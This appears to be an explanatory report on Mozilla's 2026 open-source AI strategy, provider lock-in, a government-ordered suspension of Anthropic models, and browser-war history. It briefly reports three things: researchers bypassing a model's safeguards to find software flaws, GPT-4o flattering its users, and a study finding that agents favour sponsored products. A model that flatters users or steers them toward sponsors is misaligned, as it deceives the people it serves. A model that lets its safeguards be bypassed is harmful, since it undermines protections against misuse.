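# Mozilla's "Owners, not renters" strategy for open-source AI

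## What did Mozilla publish in January 2026, and what is Mozilla?

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the blog post *Owners, not renters* on 8 January 2026 and revised it the next day. In it, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, sets out a strategy for open-source AI. Open-source AI comes with enough of its parts, and enough rights to them, for other people to use, study, change and share it. Mozilla's *Raffi Krikorian* page lists the post as his, although the blog's record gives the name of Kristina Bravo, whose account put the text online.

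Krikorian worries that people increasingly reason, create and decide through AI systems that they can neither inspect nor control, and that the companies running those systems can change the terms whenever they like. He compares the users to tenants. The systems they rent are closed, meaning that the maker keeps the model to itself and sells access. He concedes that closed AI is winning because it is easier to use. A developer can have a prototype working in minutes, and he has taken that route himself on late-night side projects. He thinks open AI is fast catching up in ability but needs to become more convenient, because it comes in dozens of separate pieces that fit together badly. He argues that open systems beat closed ones in personal computing and on the web once they had become the better deal, and that the same can happen in AI if somebody builds an open "stack" (the layers of technology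 that an application needs) out of open developer tools, data, models and computing hardware.

Krikorian bases his case for open AI on cost, ability and ease of use, so prices and test scores can count against it. He says outright that openness does not win by being more principled. *Owners, not renters* contains little evidence on any of the three, though. He names one company, Pinterest, which has attributed savings of millions of dollars to a move to open-source AI infrastructure. He gives no measurements for the claim his argument depends on most, that the gap in ability is closing and the remaining gap is one of usability.

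He then makes five commitments for 2026. Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI start-up, will join the scattered open tools into one framework, so that getting started takes no more effort than a single request to a closed provider. The Mozilla Data Collective will build a marketplace for licensed training data that gives the people who supply the data a share of its value. Mozilla will work more closely with governments and companies that are adopting "sovereign" AI, which they can run and govern without depending on a foreign supplier, and will learn from what breaks. It will also invest in start-ups and fund researchers. The fifth commitment is community work: a newsletter, meetups, hackathons, surveys of developers, and a developer track at MozFest, Mozilla's yearly conference. Krikorian attaches no budgets or user targets to the commitments, and only the first has anything like a test of success.

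### One charity and its companies

The Mozilla that makes these promises is a family of organisations. It began in 1998 as a community project to build an open-source browser from the code of a commercial one, and it gained a charitable parent, the Mozilla Foundation, in 2003. For years the Foundation and the browser company made up nearly all of it. Since 2022 Mozilla has added a venture fund, an AI start-up and a data platform, and the main members are now these:

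- The Mozilla Foundation makes grants and runs fellowships and other charitable programmes. Its executive director is Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer who used to run the news organisation The Markup.
- The Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox and earns most of the family's money, chiefly from search deals.
- MZLA Technologies makes the email program Thunderbird. In 2026 it also launched Thunderbolt, an open-source AI client for organisations that want to keep their data and AI infrastructure in their own hands.
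- Mozilla.ai, which dates from early 2023, builds open-source tools for AI developers.
- Mozilla Ventures, which dates from late 2022, buys stakes in young companies. It has backed more than 50, among them Hugging Face, a site where developers find open models and tools.
- The Mozilla Data Collective runs a platform on which communities share datasets on terms they set. It was a Foundation project when Krikorian wrote. By May 2026 it had become a separate British company, and the Mozilla Foundation (2026) had committed up to $10 million to it.

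When the post came out, the Foundation owned the whole portfolio. By June 2026, a new nonprofit, Mozilla.org, had taken over the companies and the trademarks. Mozilla likens it to an endowment. It looks after the assets, sets long-term strategy and decides how much funding each organisation gets. The Foundation still appoints most of Mozilla.org's board, so it keeps ultimate control, and every Mozilla organisation is still either a nonprofit or owned by one.

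Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, works across all of this. He ran the Foundation for 15 years and in that time launched MozFest and Common Voice, a public collection of voice recordings for training speech software. Krikorian reports to him. Mozilla (2025) announced Krikorian's appointment as the first chief technology officer for the whole portfolio on 29 September 2025. He had sat on the Foundation's board since 2023. According to Mozilla, he had earlier worked in platform engineering at Twitter and at Uber's self-driving car centre, served as the Democratic National Committee's first chief technology officer, and worked at the Emerson Collective, where he tried to bring technologists into fields such as education and immigration.

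The Corporation's chief executive is Anthony Enzor-DeMeo. He joined Mozilla from the property company Roofstock in 2024 to manage Firefox and became chief executive on 16 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025). Krikorian's post appeared about three weeks later.

Krikorian does not run the organisations that have to carry out the strategy. Each has its own board and, in Mozilla's words, "a significant degree of independence". His influence is probably greatest at Mozilla.ai, where he and Surman sit on the board. That company has the most to build under the plan. It hired John Dickerson, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, as chief executive in 2025, but Mozilla's undated page on the company's leadership lists a chief of staff and a vice-president of engineering and no chief executive. Enzor-DeMeo's company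 has no part in the five commitments. In its *State of Mozilla* report, Mozilla calls growing Firefox its biggest priority, so *Owners, not renters* covers only one part of Mozilla's work, and not the largest.

### The documents in order

Most of the plan is older than the post. In June 2025 Mozilla (2025) drew up a portfolio strategy for 2026 to 2028 that aimed to provide open-source AI for developers, AI products that consumers can trust, and AI in the public interest. Krikorian's post mainly develops the aim for developers. Mozilla had already made his diagnosis in the June strategy, writing that open-source AI "remains hard for most developers to use". It also made admissions there that Krikorian leaves out, namely that it has yet to become a player in its own right in open-source AI and has a mixed record of turning ideas into results. Mozilla warned too that the whole strategy would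 be obsolete if the big technology companies and China stopped releasing open models and no first-rank public ones appeared. Krikorian does not mention that danger, although an open stack would be of little use without good models.

Surman presented the strategy to the blog's readers in *Rewiring Mozilla*, a post Mozilla published on 20 November 2025. He explained that Mozilla judges its organisations on both mission and money, which he called a "double bottom line", and wrote that "a rebel alliance of sorts" was gathering to build a different kind of AI. He promised that the next instalment would be about "a LAMP stack for AI". LAMP stands for Linux, Apache, MySQL and PHP, open-source programs that together ran much of the early web. Krikorian draws the same comparison, and *Owners, not renters* is probably that instalment under another title. The language of owning and renting seems to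 be Krikorian's addition.

The *State of Mozilla* report followed on 27 January 2026. Surman spoke to the broadcaster CNBC about the alliance the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Mozilla Recruits Partners to Take on AI Goliaths*.

### One chatbot, built twice

The basic terms are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a dozen-person company sells bicycle parts online and wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries and returns.

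It begins with a closed model. A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model produces useful text. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private, so everyone else can use the model only through the maker's service or a licensed cloud company. The firm's developer opens an account and writes a short program. Whenever a customer types a question, the program sends it to the maker's API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), along with the shop's instructions and returns policy. The maker's computers run the model on that text and send back an answer. Running a trained model in this way is called inference.

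The maker charges by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Suppose the instructions and policy come to 1,500 tokens, the question to 50 and the answer to 200. At a thousand questions a day, the firm pays for 1.75 million tokens daily, and 1.5 million of those are the same instructions and policy, which the program resends with every question. Besides the model, the firm is paying for a package that Krikorian says includes the specialised chips, the hosting, the guardrails that block unwanted answers, the monitoring and the billing.

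A year later the firm rebuilds the chatbot on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run under the terms of its licence. Krikorian points to models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, tuned for specific tasks, which run on hardware that organisations already own. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card, and compressed versions need less. The developer downloads the weights, starts the model with a program such as Mozilla.ai's llamafile, and points the chatbot at the firm's own machine. With this setup, called self-hosting, the chatbot still sends its requests through an API, but the firm runs both ends of it. If the developer had written the first version with any-llm, a Mozilla.ai library that Mozilla describes as a single interface to various providers, the chatbot's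 code would hardly need to change.

The firm no longer pays by the token. It pays for the machine, the electricity and the developer's time, however many customers write in, and it has to find its own guardrails and monitoring. In exchange, no supplier can withdraw or change the model overnight.

The distinction between owner and renter is less clear than the slogan implies, though. Self-hosting also covers running the model on a server the firm hires by the month, where it holds a copy of the weights but rents everything else. The firm can also pay a hosting company to run the same open-weight model and go back to buying tokens through an API. It is then renting again, although it can move the model to another host.

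Not everyone would agree that the second chatbot runs on open-source AI. The firm can use and adjust the model, but if the maker has kept the training data and code private, the firm cannot find out what the model learned from or rebuild it. People disagree about how much a maker must release, and Surman still listed this as an open question in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* in August 2026. Krikorian does not define open-source AI. He asks for models that people can inspect, tune to their values and run where they need them, and many open-weight models would nearly meet that standard even with their training data kept private.

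## What does it mean to rent intelligence, and do AI providers change the terms?

The bicycle-parts firm that sends its customers' questions to a closed model gets good answers but has very little say over the model that produces them. In Mozilla's post, Krikorian objects to systems that "you don't control, can't inspect, and didn't shape". The firm lacks control because the provider can replace or withdraw the model behind the chatbot. The firm also can't inspect the weights or any instructions the provider adds to the firm's own, and it had no part in deciding how the model talks or which questions it refuses.

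Owning a copy of a model helps a lot with controlling it, but less with inspecting or shaping it. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it. Inspection gets easier mostly through experiment, because nobody can simply read billions of weights, but the owner can put a thousand variations of a question to the same fixed copy and see what changes the answer. A firm that downloads a finished model had no more say in its original training than a firm that rents one, although it can train its copy further on its own examples.

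Mozilla's argument is strongest on control, which is also the subject of its boldest claim, that "the landlord can change the terms anytime, and you have no recourse". Events since January 2026 allow a fair test of this claim about how AI companies behave.

### Layer 8

Krikorian thinks the provider matters more in AI than in most software because people are starting to reach everything else through AI. Engineers traditionally describe a network as seven layers, from the cabling at the bottom to the applications at the top. Krikorian adds a "Layer 8" for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to carry out a task. He expects agents to negotiate for people, filter their information and shape what gets recommended to them.

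Browsers used to have this position. A browser is technically a "user agent", and Krikorian thinks a good one acts for its user against the websites, for instance by blocking their ads. He asks of AI agents, "Whose side will your new user agent be on?" An agent asked to book a flight could pick the cheapest fare or the airline that pays the agent's maker a commission, and the traveller would see a booked flight either way.

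Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, challenged Krikorian at the DLD conference in Munich in January 2026, saying that people have trusted Google to choose for them for decades. Krikorian replied that Google's page of ten blue links at least showed which sources came first and which were ads, according to MediaPost's *Are We Building AI's Future on Rented Ground?*. A chatbot that gives a single polished answer doesn't show the alternatives.

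This seems right but incomplete, since Google never published its full ranking formula either. Google did give users a list of alternatives, and a chatbot that lists its sources restores some of that. A user agent can also be useful when its maker has commercial interests, as Firefox is, though most of its revenue comes from search deals. It is more reasonable to ask that users be able to notice when those interests are steering the agent, and then switch to another, than to ask that its maker have no interests of its own.

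### Seven billion AGIs

By June, Krikorian had shifted his focus from the rental terms to the providers' motives. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, that the companies renting out models have incentives "not necessarily aligned with mine", because they want to make money. He thinks they design chatbots to keep people engaged. He also cited a paper from Princeton and the University of Washington that, by his account, found that agents tend to recommend sponsored products over ones a user might want. He sees this as following the pattern set by social media and search advertising.

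As an alternative, Krikorian says, "I don't want seven AGIs. I want seven billion AGIs." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though he admits that the definition is hazy. He means that each person should have an assistant that works only for them and can be trusted with medical records and other secrets, instead of everyone sharing the assistants of a handful of companies.

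His own set-up shows how far off this is. Although he coined the slogan, he seems to rent most of the intelligence his AI agent uses. He owns the computer and the harness, Hermes, which is open-source software that runs a model in a loop as an agent. The agent logs his lunch from a photograph and finds gaps in his calendar for a doctor's visit, but he has set it up so that it cannot send email for him. It costs about $1,500 a month. He told Hendrix that moving the work from a remote data centre to his laptop's graphics chip might bring that down to $50, which he still considers too much for most people. At $50 a month each, seven billion assistants would cost $4.2 trillion a year.

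Krikorian also uses the encrypted messaging app Signal as a model. In Munich, he argued that an alternative can matter without winning, because Signal's existence pushed the rest of the industry to take encryption seriously even though most people still use WhatsApp or iMessage. In June, he pointed to Signal's design. Its engineers built a system in which they cannot read users' messages, so Signal cannot hand over the contents of a conversation if the police ask. He wants AI to protect people in the same way, through its architecture rather than a vendor's promise.

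Signal's design is harder to apply to AI than he suggests. Signal's servers only pass messages along, so they can carry text that nobody at Signal can read. A model has to process a prompt to answer it, which ordinarily exposes the text to whoever runs the machine. The nearest equivalent to Signal is therefore a model running on the user's own device, which limits the user to models small enough to fit on it.

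Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, is more sceptical of open-source AI than Krikorian is. In an interview that the AI Now Institute prepared for the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, Whittaker said that open source arguably decentralised power in ordinary software but does not do so in AI.

Krikorian told Hendrix that he wants companies like Anthropic and OpenAI to exist at the extreme frontier, where the work takes enormous capital, and wants everyday use to move to open systems that run locally. This position is much milder than the January post, in which he described renting intelligence as the future he does not want.

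### The June 2026 shutdown

The most dramatic change of terms so far came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted organisations doing defensive security work. At 5:21pm Eastern time, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both from every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned the models off for everybody. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter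 containing the order came from the Commerce Department.

Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script sending Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute that evening. The script got a reply at 9:57pm Eastern time and an error at 9:59pm, with advice to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The cut-off came about four and a half hours after the order, and most customers presumably did not know about the order before then. According to Anthropic's guidance, as relayed by 9to5Mac, sessions in progress ended with an error, and developers had to switch their programs to another Claude model.

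Moving to Opus 4.8 was quick for individual users but took more work for companies that had built a suspended model into their products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised clients to find every internal tool that might call the suspended models, even indirectly, reroute or disable it, and record when they did so. The firm also warned that switching to another model might need a review, because customer contracts or industry rules could restrict which model handled the data. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in both the cybersecurity and technology industries.

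The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that several weaker ones could also do them. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian objected that the government had published no threshold for such an order and no technical finding, and that the order could not be contested and had no independent review. He did not dispute that the models were powerful. David Sacks, who defended the order, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, while Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a minor one. Krikorian pointed out that the public record did not show who was right.

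Customers had no formal recourse, and the government decided the order in which they got the models back. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a select group, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the cut-off, but foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 were still waiting to get it back.

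Fable 5 also returned on different terms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new safety filter, trained to block the technique in the Amazon report, and acknowledged that the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July; after that, they had to use credits.

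Krikorian has emphasized this episode, writing in the summary of his July essay *AI Shouldn't Require a Permission Slip* that American companies "learned they'd been renting permission all along". He puts the shutdown at one day. The episode is strong evidence that users can lose access to a rented model overnight. But Anthropic, the provider, opposed the order and lobbied to have it lifted. A government held the power that mattered, whereas the January post presents governments mainly as fellow victims of dependence on foreign platforms. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, describes the danger more precisely as one government's ability to cut off technology that others use.

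A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have had no disruption on 12 June, because an order to Anthropic could not affect files already on its disks. But it would never have had Fable 5. The advantage of owning was being able to keep using its model, and the value of that depends on how good open models are.

### Retirements and other routine changes

Most changes of terms involve no government and get no news coverage. For example, providers retire old models, and a program that relies on one stops working unless somebody updates it.

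Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Its *Model deprecations* lists eight retirements between January and November 2026. If the bicycle-parts firm had built its chatbot on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, it would have received notice on 30 September 2026 and lost the model on 30 November, after about 14 months of service. Requests to a retired model fail. The firm could switch to the recommended replacement, but it would first have to check that the new model still described the returns policy correctly.

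Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that customers have to migrate and researchers lose the models they were studying. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again some day. In October it also removed the "temperature" setting, which developers had used to make a model's wording more or less random, from its API and told them to influence the model through their instructions instead. This is a small example of what Krikorian describes, because developers had written the setting into their programs and the provider removed it after deciding that current models did not need it.

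OpenAI's minimum notice for its main models is longer, at six months. It gives three months for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. Customers can ask its sales team about paying for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running, so large customers can sometimes continue using one.

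Customers can often tolerate a provider replacing one model with another, but it is worse when the provider gives up the whole line of business. In March 2026 OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would end API access to its Sora video models, and recommended no replacement. In May it began closing its self-service fine-tuning, which lets customers train an OpenAI model further on their own examples. The service closed to new customers at once, and the last existing ones will lose access on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the model underneath, and those built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are due to stop working on 23 October 2026. A customer who had spent months preparing examples and testing the result could keep only the examples, whereas someone who tunes an open-weight model keeps the tuned model too. Of all the routine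 changes, this is probably the best argument for owning.

Ordinary users get less notice than developers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove the model again on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Developers could still use it through the API, and organisations on the Enterprise and Edu plans could switch on some older models for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Individual subscribers could keep using GPT-4o only if they learned to use the API.

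GPT-4o is an awkward case for Krikorian's two complaints taken together. Some of the people who fought to keep it had grown attached to a model known for flattering its users, the sort of design he blames on misaligned incentives. If they had owned it, they could have kept both the model and its flattery permanently.

The evidence on prices is mostly a forecast. Krikorian said in CXOTalk's video interview *Mozilla CTO* that one engineer in the Mozilla family had used Claude so heavily in a month that the same work would have cost $10,000 through the API. Mozilla paid $200 for a subscription. He expects such subsidies to shrink once the AI companies list their shares, as happened with fares at Uber, where he used to work, but he doubts the price will reach $10,000. He may well be right, but his example only shows that heavy users currently get a large discount.

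He also warned in that interview that a provider short of capacity could send requests to a different model without telling the user, but he gave no example. Anthropic reroutes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, but it does so for safety reasons and tells the user.

### When the landlord refuses, or stops building

Renters faced a different kind of change in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers kept the models they were using. Anthropic still lists Fable 5.2, its newest generally available model, as active and does not plan to retire it before November 2027. But customers who want the next upgrade must wait, with no fixed release date, or go to a competitor. Owners of open-weight models aren't guaranteed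 new ones either, because the makers can stop publishing them at any time, as Mozilla itself warned in its 2025 strategy.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to change its terms to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist, as Dey, Dastin and Thomas (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

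That is very close to Krikorian's argument, except that the Pentagon is the one renting. He cites a US national-security memo meant to stop companies from switching off or weakening AI that soldiers depend on, or from significantly changing it without the government's agreement. He notes that the memo does not protect civilians, and that in June the government did to millions of them roughly what it forbids companies to do to the military.

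The dispute also shows that some people welcome a provider that sets rules for its users. Anthropic could refuse the military only because it kept control of its models. A developer that has published its weights can write limits into the licence, but it cannot cut off access when a user ignores them.

These cases support Krikorian's claim that providers change the terms, which they do routinely and sometimes within hours. But "no recourse" is too strong for most of the cases. Customers usually had notice and a replacement, and in one case a protest worked. Their recourse depended heavily on who they were. The Pentagon could blacklist its supplier, a large company could negotiate for dedicated capacity, and a subscriber could complain.

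### Four degrees of ownership

Two arrangements from the chatbot example fall between using a closed API and running a model on one's own machine. One uses an open-weight model through a hosting company's service, and the other runs it on a rented server. A hosting company can retire a model too. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers such a service, emails customers 14 days beforehand by default, far less notice than Anthropic or OpenAI gives for a main model.

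| Arrangement | Who can cut it off? | Who can alter the model? | Who can watch its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through the maker's API | The maker, or a government with power over the maker | The maker | The maker, and any cloud company it sells through |
| Open-weight model on someone else's service | The host, though the customer can move the same model elsewhere | The host, by changing the version or its settings | The host |
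| Open-weight model on rented machines | The company that rents out the machines | The customer | The customer; the cloud company may have the technical means |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own hardware | Nobody from a distance | The customer | The customer, if no other software sends data out |

Krikorian's post gives less attention to monitoring than to control, but providers can also change the terms on which they monitor customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admitted that it had lost goodwill with customers as a result. Anthropic's reason was serious, but a hospital or law firm that had built its procedures around shorter retention still had to accept the new rule or use another model.

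Each step down the table also gives the customer more work. When nobody else can alter the model, the customer has to fix it. A customer that runs the model on its own machine can't be cut off by a host, but has to deal with hardware failures itself. Most of the practical gain arguably comes at the second row, where a firm still pays by the token and runs no machines, but can leave its host and keep its model.

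### The case for renting, and Mozilla's reply

For many users, renting is the sensible choice. It requires no capital. The bicycle-parts firm can start for a few dollars and stop the same afternoon, whereas if it bought a machine that turned out to be too small, it would lose that money. Renters also get improvements with little effort. Anthropic's retirement of Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months, which some customers may complain about, reflects how fast better models arrive, and few people would want to be using the best model of two years ago. Michael Krigsman, the host of CXOTalk, told Krikorian that he always wants the best possible model because he wants the best possible answer when he asks for help.

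A provider also takes on some of the work and some of the blame. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had outside experts and specialists from two governments spend thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, which no small firm could arrange for a model it had downloaded. A business can also ask a provider to accept liability for certain failures in a contract, whereas a firm that runs a free model has nobody to sue. That protection is limited, because when models were suspended in June, customers had to do the tracing and rerouting themselves, according to Greenberg Traurig.

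Competition should also restrain AI providers. Several companies sell models of similar quality, so one that raised prices sharply or treated its customers badly would lose them. On this view, customers who can easily switch providers do not need to own a model.

Krikorian's best answer is that companies that rent AI overestimate how easily they can switch providers. He told CXOTalk about a survey by Zapier, a company that connects business software, in which about 85 percent of enterprises believed they could switch, but only about 30 percent of those that tried managed it. He was quoting from memory, and the figures do not show what stopped the rest, but the work involved is an obvious explanation. A company writes its instructions around how one model behaves and connects its tools to one provider's API, and it has to test all of this again after switching.

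He therefore recommends that companies put a layer of software between themselves and the AI supplier, as they already do with cloud computing, so that they can credibly threaten to leave. Mozilla.ai's version is Otari, formerly any-llm, a router that sends each request to the model the customer chooses. He also wants companies to record the prompts they actually use and run them on each new model to see whether a cheaper or open one would be good enough. He thinks Krigsman may be right to prefer the best model, but that few people who share this preference have measured what they get for the money.

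Krikorian told CXOTalk that his whole position comes down to "choice and, competition". In *AI Shouldn't Require a Permission Slip* he accepts that frontier models are worth renting and objects to renting for "the other ninety percent of the work", so he is no longer arguing that everyone should own. He does not explain where the ninety percent figure comes from, and it matters because the case for renting gets weaker as the share of work that doesn't need a frontier model grows.

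A router by itself only makes it easier to switch between rented models. That would have been enough in June, when the order covered two models from one company and a customer could switch to OpenAI within minutes. But it would not help a German company if Washington restricted every leading American model at once, unless the router could also use an open-weight model already running on machines outside American control. It would be worth the company keeping such a model ready even if it were somewhat worse than the one it normally rents.

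## Does the history of browsers and Linux show that open systems win?

Keeping an open model in reserve only makes sense if someone keeps making good ones. Krikorian expects open AI to become much more than a reserve, mostly because of history. His post for Mozilla cites four cases in which open systems beat closed ones: the Firefox browser against Microsoft's Internet Explorer, the personal computer, the web against the online services AOL and CompuServe, and LAMP, the free programs that ran much of the early web. He concludes that openness wins when it is "cheaper, more capable, and just as easy to use".

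Taken literally, that is close to a truism, because a product that is cheaper, better and no harder to use should win whether or not its code is open. It is more useful to test Krikorian's explanation that openness tends to produce those advantages because many more people can experiment with an open system and build on it. It also matters who had control after the open system won, since control is the main thing he wants from open AI.

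### From 95 percent to 55

According to Krikorian, Internet Explorer had 95 percent of the browser market twenty-five years ago, and Firefox cut that to 55 percent "in just a few years". Surman used the same numbers in November 2025.

The starting figure is accurate to within about a year. *IE Usage Falls Below 90 Percent in Both Major Surveys* (Bekker, 2005) reported that two firms tracking browser use put Internet Explorer's share at roughly 95 to 96 percent from 2002. Firefox 1.0 came out in November 2004, and by February 2005 both firms put Internet Explorer's share below 90 percent.

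For several years Firefox was Internet Explorer's only serious challenger. It had a share of nearly 10 percent by the end of 2005, according to a third tracker, Net Applications (Redmond Channel Partner, *Firefox Held Nearly 10 Percent Share at Year's End*, 2006). On the same tracker, Internet Explorer was down to nearly 74 percent in May 2008 (Letzing, *Microsoft's browser sees notable decline in usage*, 2009). Chrome played no part in that fall, because Google did not release it until September 2008. Firefox passed 20 percent in November 2008 (Fortune, *Mac Internet share hits record 8.87%; Windows drops below 90%*, 2008).

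Estimates of Internet Explorer's market share varied with the counting method. Net Applications counted visitors, while StatCounter counted page views, which gave more weight to people who browsed a lot. Those people were probably more likely to have chosen their own browser. In December 2009 Net Applications still had Internet Explorer at 63 percent, according to *Internet Explorer Loses Ground in 2009* (2010). In September 2010 StatCounter had it at 49.87 percent, according to *Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser falls below 50% of worldwide market* (2010), while Net Applications had it at almost 60 percent, according to Fortune's *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE* (2010). Chrome took the lead in May 2012, according to StatCounter (2012).

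| Date | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome | Tracker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | 95.5% | – | – | WebSideStory | Bekker |
| February 2005 | 89.9% | 5.7% | – | WebSideStory | Bekker |
| December 2005 | 85.1% | nearly 10% | – | Net Applications | Redmond Channel Partner |
| November 2008 | 69.8% | just over 20% | – | Net Applications | Fortune |
| December 2009 | 63% | 24.5% | 4.5% | Net Applications | *Internet Explorer Loses Ground in 2009* |
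| September 2010 | 49.9% | 31.5% | 11.5% | StatCounter | StatCounter |
| May 2012 | 32.1% | 25.6% | 32.4% | StatCounter | StatCounter |

Internet Explorer's share fell to 55 percent in StatCounter's monthly figures for January 2010, a little over five years after Firefox 1.0. Firefox had most of the rest, with just under 32 percent, while Chrome had 6 percent and Safari and Opera together had about 6. Mozilla's claim is therefore about right on StatCounter, the tracker whose figures favor it.

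But Firefox's share peaked at about this level. Between January 2010 and May 2012, Chrome's share rose by 26 percentage points, while Internet Explorer's fell by 23 and Firefox's by 6. Chrome now accounts for about two-thirds of web use and Firefox for under 3 percent.

Most of Chrome's code is open source, and Microsoft now builds its own browser, Edge, on the same code. In that sense, open source won the browser war. But Google decides most of what goes into that code, so control of the browser moved from Microsoft to Google.

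### What the regulators did

Competition authorities may also deserve some credit. A US court judgment in force from 2002 to 2011 barred Microsoft from practices that had shut rival software out of Windows. In 2007 the U.S. Department of Justice cited competition from Firefox, Opera and Safari as a sign that the judgment was working. It took credit again when the judgment expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department’s landmark judgment against Microsoft will expire* (2011). The timing doesn't fit this claim very well, because Internet Explorer kept about 95 percent of the market for well over a year under the judgment and slipped only as Firefox arrived. The judgment may still have stopped Microsoft from treating Firefox as it had treated Netscape, the browser it defeated in the 1990s, but market shares can't show whether it did.

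The European Commission's later *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009) objected that PC makers had to take Internet Explorer with Windows and could only add another browser beside it. To settle the case, Microsoft agreed to show European users a menu of browsers, which it began doing in March 2010. StatCounter thought the menu might have pushed Internet Explorer below half of the world market. However, Internet Explorer lost about 13 percent of its European share in the year to September 2010, hardly more than the 12 percent it lost worldwide in the year to July. Technology Liberation Front's *Against Browser Ballot Mandates* (2009) had opposed the menu as unnecessary, noting that Firefox already seemed to lead in Hungary and Slovakia without one.

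The menu did seem to help Mozilla. Microsoft left it out of a Windows 7 update for 18 months, and Mozilla's Harvey Anderson said that Firefox downloads fell by 63 percent, to 20,000 a day, then rose to 50,000 once it was back. The Slashdot contributor nk497 relayed those figures in *Windows Browser Ballot Glitch Cost Firefox 6-9 Million Downloads* and cautioned that Chrome's success might explain part of the difference.

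Mitchell Baker, then Mozilla's chair, did not think Firefox proved much about open competition. In a 2009 post on the blog Lizard Wrangler, Baker called Firefox "an anomaly", the only product to have weakened Microsoft's position, and argued that only a public-benefit organisation could have managed it. Baker also recalled that Microsoft had stopped developing its browser and disbanded the team after taking more than 90 percent of the market, so Firefox at first competed with a product that had been neglected for years.

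Microsoft resumed work on Internet Explorer in early 2005. Bekker reported that it decided to release a new version at about the time Firefox reached 25 million downloads in 100 days. This fits what Krikorian says about Signal, that an alternative can improve an industry without winning it. This is probably the best lesson for Mozilla from the browser war.

### Open hardware, closed software

Krikorian writes that early open personal computers were rougher than the polished closed ones but won anyway. He names no machines, but the IBM PC and Apple's Macintosh fit the description. IBM built its 1981 PC largely from parts that anyone could buy, and published its technical details. Companies such as Compaq soon sold compatible machines, and competition between them drove prices down. This part of the history supports Krikorian, because openness made the hardware cheaper and more varied.

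The PC's operating system was closed, though, and Microsoft had kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Open hardware helped create the monopoly that Firefox later had to compete against, because each new maker of compatible PCs became another Microsoft customer. By 2009 Windows had held around 90 percent of the market for ten years, according to the European Commission.

Similarly, if open AI models become plentiful and interchangeable, profits and control may move to whoever owns the scarce resources they run on. Krikorian himself calls computing hardware "the choke point".

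### AOL, CompuServe and the web

AOL and CompuServe sold access to their own online services. Customers dialled in, paid by the hour or month, and got the email, news and forums the company had arranged. A business had to make a deal with AOL to appear on its service, but to appear on the web it only had to put a site on a server. In 1993, CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, had made the technology free for anyone to use.

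The web is Krikorian's best case, because its openness directly caused its advantage over closed services like AOL. Each new site made the web more useful to everybody on it, and no single company could commission material as quickly as people added sites. AOL itself lasted for years largely by selling access to the web.

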